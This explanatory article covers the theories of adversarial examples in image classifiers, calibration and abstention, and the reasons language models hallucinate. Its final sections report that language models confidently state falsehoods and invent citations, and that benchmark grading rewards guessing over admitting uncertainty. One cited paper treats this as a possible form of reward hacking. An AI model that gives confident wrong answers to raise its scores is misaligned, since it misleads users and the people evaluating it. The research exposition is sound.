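*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the data. Suppose there are two categories of image, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f(x) is a number computed from an image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the worst allowed change to each image. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels might predict the category well but reverse when each pixel changes by 1%. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using such a feature.

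In their main test, the researchers trained a network on images that looked mislabelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", though to a person it was still plainly a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They chose the false labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "frog".

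| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, false labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the more informative result, despite its lower accuracy, because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call every real dog a frog and score close to zero. The 43.7% must come from the faint alterations, which evidently contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the category. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

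This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the brittle patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

Unlike a shortcut such as the mark on the X-rays, a brittle feature can keep working on new photographs as long as nobody tampers with them. An ordinary test therefore doesn't reveal the weakness, and a network that didn't use such features might well score lower.

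The result of a companion experiment is less certain. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a network that resisted attack, and found that ordinary training on these images produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly under alterations of up to 3/255 per pixel, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the kind of network that had supplied the features. The new network used brittle features even though its training images were built from a resistant network's features, so data alone does not determine which features a network will use.

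### More features than dimensions

Other researchers look for the cause in how a network stores features. A layer's activations form a vector, and a network often stores a feature as a direction in that vector space. With two activations, the space is a plane, which has room for two directions at right angles. The network can read each of those two features without interference from the other. A third direction in the plane must overlap with at least one of them. Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions, which causes such overlaps.

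Overlap between features usually does little harm because few features are active at once. Suppose that a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and that the network subtracts 0.5 from the feature's reading to ignore weak interference. A normal image might activate three of the others at strength 1, which adds at most 0.3 and has no effect. An attacker can change all 100 by 0.06 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. The total is 100 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.6, which exceeds 0.5 and switches on the feature even though it is absent from the picture. Small changes add up inside the network just as they do in the linear account, and the false activation can help to cause others in the next layer.

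Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to attack when they represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the networks packed in and the easier they were to attack, apart from a dip where features lined up in opposite pairs. Training against attacks also reduced superposition, so the effect ran in both directions, though the resistant networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict.

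Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ImageNet classifiers, using a second network designed to separate overlapping features. This network reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that the resistant classifiers' features overlap less. In the last stage of an ordinary classifier, an average of 126 features were active for normal images and 351 for images altered by projected gradient descent. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition caused the errors, and the researchers accept that there may be other causes.

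In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) had a network pick which of several groups of numbers had the largest total. Because this task has an exact right answer, they could check whether an alteration had fooled the network or had really changed the answer. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts at each size of alteration produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the alterations closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between features.

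The same experiments suggest that attacks also transfer because correlations in the data lead different networks to arrange their features similarly. When the data had strong correlations, networks with different random starts settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% carried over.

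The evidence is weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and used the overlaps in that layer to predict each attack's side effects. For example, an attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten categories, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer showed the effect mainly when they were trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, a standard precaution against overfitting, which reduced the number of dimensions they actually used. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

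### What a classifier throws away

A group at the University of Iowa has a related theory that classifiers have this weakness because they use so little of the input. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) called this compression in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. *Trust but Verify* (2019) illustrated it as a projection, which keeps some dimensions of the input and discards the rest.

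A classifier that uses only a few of an image's dimensions could be fooled by a much smaller change than one that uses them all. Suppose that images have N dimensions, and that typical images from two categories differ by about the same amount s in each. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is s√N. A classifier that uses every dimension and picks the nearer category is fooled only by a change of at least half that distance, s√N/2. If a classifier uses only M dimensions, an attacker can ignore the others, and a change of s√M/2 is enough. This is √(M/N) times the size of the change needed to fool the full classifier. For a classifier that uses 10 of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions, that is √(10/784), or about 11%. Using fewer dimensions increases vulnerability to random noise much less, because most of the noise falls in the dimensions that the classifier ignores.

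In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024, accepted at ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues prove a more extreme version. They consider d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label, and a network that gives each point a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for the others. When d is 784, the score for one label must be zero at the other 783 points. Those points span every direction but one, so in the simplest, linear case the score can depend only on the remaining direction. The labelled point's component in that direction is typically about 1, out of a total length of about 28. An attacker needs a change of roughly that size, however large d is, while a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands a change of nearly 20. The network therefore tolerates only about 1/√d of the change that it is possible to withstand.

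The comparison with a best possible classifier improves on the linear account. Gao and colleagues point out that any classifier is easier to fool with aimed changes than with random ones, so that difference alone can't be the flaw in neural networks. They also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about brittle features, which they regard as fragments of robust ones. On that view, removing the fragments from the data would be a mistake, and the network should use the rest of the feature as well. Lu said in a University of Iowa (2026) announcement that adversarial fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data".

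Still, "the root cause" is a strong phrase for what these theorems show. The simplest one requires random data, as many labels as dimensions, and exact scores of 0 and 1, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten categories. The paper extends the result to other settings, including nonlinear networks, and reports that its predictions match experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet classifiers. These results make compression a serious candidate for a major cause, but they don't show that it is the only one.

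### One cause or several?

The theories overlap a good deal. Superposition is a kind of compression, and a brittle pattern in the data has to be stored as some direction in the network. They all predict that an attack will exploit something systematic, but Crawford and colleagues asked whether some adversarial examples are just flaws in one particular network.

Researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 network and gave the altered images to four others of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts. If the four changed their answers too, the alteration had probably changed a feature of the data. If they barely responded, the researchers called the example an adversarial bug. They scored each response on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as between two real images of the categories concerned. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64%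 of successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small attacks therefore often rely on quirks of a single network, while attacks at 8/255 almost always use features that the networks share.

The two kinds also behaved differently. After the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples still produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted, while 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the right answer. A training method that keeps the loss low under small weight changes cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 40% to 16%, but did not change how large an alteration had to be to disturb the shared features. Training against attacks roughly quadrupled that size. Since the first method reduced the bugs without making the shared features harder to disturb, there are probably two mechanisms, and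 a theory with a single cause is incomplete.

The measurement assumes that networks with different random starts learn the same features. Carter and colleagues found a case where they did not, in which one network classified poorly from the few pixels that were enough for a network that differed only in its random start. The measurement would count a real pattern as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned it, so the true share of bugs may be lower. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds as ends of a spectrum.

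### Training on the worst case

The most widely used defence does not depend on which theory is right. Adversarial training replaces the usual goal, a low average loss on the training images, with a low average loss after the worst allowed change to each image:

min over weights θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over changes δ of size at most ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the computer first attacks the current network to find damaging changes. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their correct labels. An attack of ten gradient steps needs ten extra passes through the network and back for every adjustment, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

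In the first experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, as expected if random pushes cancel out. These figures are for a weak, one-step attack, and many other defences that looked good at first failed against stronger ones. Researchers therefore now report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest known alteration within the limit. The RobustBench leaderboard measures this with a standard set of four attacks. A better attack could still lower the figure, and only a mathematical proof can show that no such attack exists.

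Crawford and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training for one network design on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.7% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.8% and 61.6%. When the limit was doubled to 16/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 14.2%.

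The loss in ordinary accuracy is often hard to see, because papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an unprotected network would be. Bunzel (2026) calculated this loss in *VanillaBench* for 186 robust networks from RobustBench. The table covers the 166 tested with a limit on how much each pixel could change. Its "cost" column compares each network with an unprotected one of the same or a similar design.

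| Test set | Limit per pixel | Robust networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost in ordinary accuracy | Best unprotected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, which has entries for that test up to 2024, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.3% when an attacker could change them by about 3%. Its error rate on unaltered images was about thirteen times that of the best unprotected network, though part of the gap reflects other differences between the two networks. A hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier came closest to the best unprotected network's accuracy on unaltered images, at 4.3 percentage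 points behind.

The theories differ on whether making a network robust must reduce its accuracy. If brittle features help to classify ordinary photographs, giving them up should lower accuracy, though Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which a network can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If superposition is the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect the trade-off to be unavoidable, because a network without superposition has room for fewer features. Making networks smaller and more efficient may also make them less robust. Barsbey et al. (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks with easily compressed structure had weaknesses that persisted under adversarial training.

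Adversarial training can do more harm than good for a classifier that nobody is trying to fool, because it adds errors on ordinary images while protecting against inputs that almost never occur by chance. It also doesn't reliably make the remaining errors easier to spot. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers to altered images.

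## Why are classifiers so sure when they are wrong?

Softmax turns logits into probabilities without any check on how often the network is right. Answers given at 99% confidence may not be correct about 99% of the time, depending on how the network was trained and how closely the input resembles its training data.

### How training inflates confidence

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Softmax turns these into 73% confidence in "cat". If training then makes the last layer's weights and biases ten times as large, the logits become 20 and 10, and the confidence rises to over 99.99%. If the photograph does show a cat, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005, so training rewards the change even though the network's answers stay the same.

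Training on images the network gets wrong lowers its confidence. If the photograph shows a dog, the same change raises the loss from 1.3 to 10. But a large network eventually classifies almost all its training images correctly, so few errors remain to lower its confidence, even though it still makes plenty of mistakes on new images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed the result in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on those images rose because its probabilities became less accurate.

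### Measuring the gap

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, researchers sort test answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows invented results for 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 55 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
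| 70–90% | 200 | 140 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 644 | 98% | 92% | 6 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.7 points. In the top bin, where confidence averaged 98%, a well-calibrated network would have made 14 errors, but this one made 56.

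A network can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. This network is right 83.9% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 83.9%, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that within one family of networks, the more accurate ones could look better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 10 points in the example.

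### What changed after 2017

Guo and colleagues reported that the 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller and less accurate design from the 1990s. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider, and as engineers relaxed the penalty on large weights. Many researchers concluded that more accurate networks would be more overconfident.

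It is no longer safe to assume that newer, more accurate networks are overconfident. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 networks from 16 families, and some of the newest designs were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current networks tend to be underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet with an expected calibration error of 9.4 points, while a Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 3.8 points. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, but it sends people more cases to check than necessary. A network that is underconfident on familiar images can also still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

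### Confidence far from the training data

The striped "school bus" and wiggly "starfish" mentioned earlier come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers started with random images, altered them at random, and kept whichever version gave the network the most confidence in each category. Within 50 rounds, a digit classifier with an error rate of under 1% labeled images that looked nothing like digits as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with altered pixels alone. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was 22%, though it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 categories. When the researchers used a program that draws regular patterns, the median rose to 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

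Many of these fooling images contained a feature that distinguishes the category from others, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Softmax only scores the listed answers against each other, so one strong cue can produce high confidence without the rest of the object. Retraining the digit network with an extra category for fooling images did not solve the problem, because the same search then found new ones. Some images also fooled other networks. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) reports that Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed a phone app at the wiggly lines and got "starfish" too.

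Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident on extreme enough inputs. Multiplying every number in an input by a growing factor α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. The linear regions described in the previous section are convex, so the line can't re-enter a region after leaving it. A ReLU network has a finite number of these regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there.

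In that region, each logit is a fixed multiple of α plus a constant. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 3α and the logit for "dog" is 2α + 4, so the gap is α − 4. Confidence in "cat" is 99.8% at α = 10 and over 99.9999% at α = 20, and it keeps approaching 100% as α grows, however little the input resembles a cat. The proof requires only that no two categories have the same multiplier in the final region.

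The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, but this limit gave ordinary networks little protection in tests by Hein and colleagues. They scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a digit network to 28 for one trained on house numbers. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still produced a confidence above 95%.

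Changing the network's design can remove the effect. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input, keeps the logits within bounds. But bounded logits can still be 20 and 10, a gap large enough to make the network almost certain. They also add a "none of these" category whose logit depends on the squares of the last layer's activations. Far from the data, this logit outgrows the others, which grow only linearly, so the network chooses this category.

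### Rescaling with a temperature

The simplest repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature. With T = 10, logits of 20 and 10 become 2 and 1 again, and the confidence returns to 73%. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training. Because T is a single number, it is unlikely to overfit these examples unless there are so few that the network classifies them all correctly. In that case, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%.

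Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the network's accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits guarantees this. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It still works well on current networks if the new data come from the same source. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), Hao, Lu and colleagues used it to reduce a leading ImageNet classifier's ECE from 26.2 to 3.0 points on held-out photographs.

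This gives a rule such as "check anything below 90%" a known meaning for an operator, but it doesn't make errors easier to find. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so someone who can check only the 50 least certain will see the same 50 as before.

### When the temperature no longer fits

A temperature that suits one hospital may not suit another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in one collection of chest X-rays, then tested them on another hospital system's X-rays. The networks were underconfident on the first collection, so the best temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence. On the second hospital system's X-rays, the AUC was 7 to 13 points lower. Temperature scaling barely changed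 the ECE there, but it raised the average confidence in wrong answers for all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 72% to 76%.

Any temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones, so the useful finding is that calibration didn't improve in return. The researchers had only 202 images for choosing the temperatures. Still, a hospital that installed the rescaled network would have received more confident errors with no benefit to offset them.

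Minderer and colleagues are more optimistic about shifts of this kind, because calibration deteriorated only slowly in their best networks when they blurred or otherwise degraded the images. It also deteriorated less in larger networks. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found calibration much less stable on satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that convert an image into activations for a small final layer to classify. On two sets of colour images, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 2.3 points in clear conditions and 44 points under heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling could not counteract this increase. Good calibration under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of good calibration under another.

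Temperature scaling also assumes that each example has one right answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used photographs each labelled by about 50 people and pairs of sentences each judged by 100. The temperature that best matched the spread of human answers was 1.3 to 3.5 times the one chosen using single labels. This difference hardly affected the quality of the probabilities for photographs, but the effect was about 28 times as large for sentences, where people disagreed more. The models were small, and some were right only about half the time on the sentences. If doctors often disagree about a diagnosis, engineers should set the temperature using several opinions per case.

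### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues tested this score with a CIFAR-10 network, setting the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test photographs passed. They also trained a second network to give low confidence to random noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

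| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence, ordinary network | Mean confidence, noise-trained network | Share passed as familiar, ordinary network | Share passed as familiar, noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.7% |

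The extra training almost eliminated confidence in noise without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also helped a great deal with photographs of house numbers, but made no useful difference for the CIFAR-100 photographs or the classrooms, which are more like the training images. A detector like this could warn an operator about a broken sensor, but it could still miss most unfamiliar scenes that resemble the training photographs. It would also raise a false alarm for 5% of familiar inputs.

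Engineers can get a different signal from an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starts. If one network gives "truck" 99% and another gives it 1%, the average is 50%, and an operator can treat the disagreement as a reason to check the image. Underspecification helps here, because networks that agree on ordinary test images may rely on different cues and disagree on strange ones. But if the training data contain a strong shortcut, all the networks may learn it and give the same wrong answer.

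Ensembles did not fix the overconfidence that Lehmann and colleagues found under cloud. This was a hard test for the method because the researchers never retrained the encoders. The members of each ensemble therefore probably did mostly the same calculations. Fully separate networks might do better, but five of them need five times as much computation as one.

### Deciding when to hand over

A classifier can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of cases it still answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. In the invented results above, answering everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 16.1%. Abstaining below 70% confidence reduces coverage to 90% and risk to 12.9%, and abstaining below 90% confidence reduces them to 70% and 8%. With the 90% threshold, a person has 300 cases to check, and the classifier still makes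 56 confident errors.

Abstention depends on a model being less confident in its errors than in its correct answers, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models that decide whether text is harmful. Sending the least confident half of the cases to people reduced every model's error rate on the rest, but by much more for some models than for others. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one, penalizing both errors and abstentions. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the networks abstained on more than about 70% of images.

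The handover also has to be practical. A radiologist may have time to read 300 extra scans, but if a car's classifier abstained on 30% of the 30 pictures its camera takes each second, it would hand over nine pictures a second. The car would have to use its other sensors first, and alert the driver only if the uncertainty lasted.

Under the heaviest cloud in the satellite tests, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 15%, yet they abstained on almost nothing. An operator waiting for low confidence would have seen no reason to step in. Measuring cloud cover separately, and having a person take over when it passes a set limit, would not depend on the classifier's confidence.

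## Why do language models state falsehoods?

Language models can be confidently wrong too, even when the user lets them decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact.

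The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, trace hallucinations to two causes. The first phase of training, next-token prediction, leads models to make some false statements even if the training text contains none. The tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

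### The "is it valid?" problem

Take all the plausible texts that a model could produce, and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E. Now consider a classification test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

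error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Apart from the two corrections, a model generates errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies items in the test.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The model labels an error valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The test picks that error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.

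The model labels a valid text invalid only if it gives that text a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model gives the group of all texts rated that low the same total probability as the training source does, and the source puts all of that probability on valid texts. But the model can put at most |V|/|E| on valid texts in the group, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each. The rest of the group's probability must fall on errors. The factor of two appears again because valid texts make up only half the test.

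Birthdays show how the terms combine. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model cannot abstain, has learned nothing about a person's birthday, and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid, including the true one. Its misclassification rate is 50%, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to one decimal place.

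The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. It equals 1 for a question with one right and one wrong answer, which makes the bound useless. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

The other correction, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training source gives them. Training tends to shrink δ. If the source gives those texts 70% and the model gives them 60%, raising the model's probabilities for the whole group would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training has not reached a minimum. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first phase of training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

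### Facts that appear only once

A language model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur constantly, but no pattern lets it predict a person's birthday from their name. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates the error rate on such arbitrary facts from the share of them that appear only once in the training data.

Suppose a text collection states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is about 200/1,000, or 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions will concern birthdays missing from the collection, and nearly every date the model gives for them will be wrong. A model that has completed only the first phase of training should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20%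 of birthday questions. The 200 birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how often users will ask about missing ones, and the model may have memorised all 200.

The full theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements whose fact appears once and N is the number of statements. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is 19% for a billion statements and 8% for a million. For the 1,000 in the example it is below zero, so "at least 20%" holds only for very large collections. The researchers also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so the true minimum is not much higher than the bound. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments that largely confirm the link between single mentions, calibration and hallucination.

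The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the training text has no errors, and that questions come from the same source as the training text, in the same proportions. Real training text contains falsehoods, which probably raise the error rate. The proof does not depend on any particular network design.

Calibration is the most important assumption, because it stops the model from abstaining more often than its training text does. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, find that δ is close to 1 for such a model, so the bound no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues describe another exception, a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination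 is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first phase of training.

Single mentions in the training data also don't explain every falsehood. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's scoring instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

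Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When told always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini scored lower in the first comparison because it abstained, not because it had learned fewer facts.

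The usual remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1−t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when confidence is above the threshold. The table shows the choice for a model that is 80% confident and well calibrated.

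| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

Penalties of this kind are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. If the question omits the penalty, a model that often abstains will score best under one scoring rule and a model that rarely abstains will score best under another. If the question states it, a single model can do well under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. The researchers want open rubrics in the main benchmarks because developers give much less attention to separate hallucination tests.

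### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

In the *Nature* experiments, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

Smaller models did worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. The models evidently reacted to the wording, not the stakes. They barely responded to the threshold even when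 Moon supplied the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that abstention stayed low as stated penalties rose, and that models lost heavily on difficult questions.

These results don't refute the proposal that developers will train models differently once the main benchmarks change. But Moon tried such training, with mixed results. One model trained with thresholds in its prompts did not follow new thresholds consistently. Another, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. In earlier work that Moon reviews, training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to adapt to all of them.

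There is also little direct evidence that grading keeps models hallucinating. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, treats the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random and measure hallucination and needless abstention on the same questions. Guessing provably raises a model's score under ordinary grading, but it is still unknown how much of today's hallucination would disappear under different grading.

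### Can a model tell what it has not learned?

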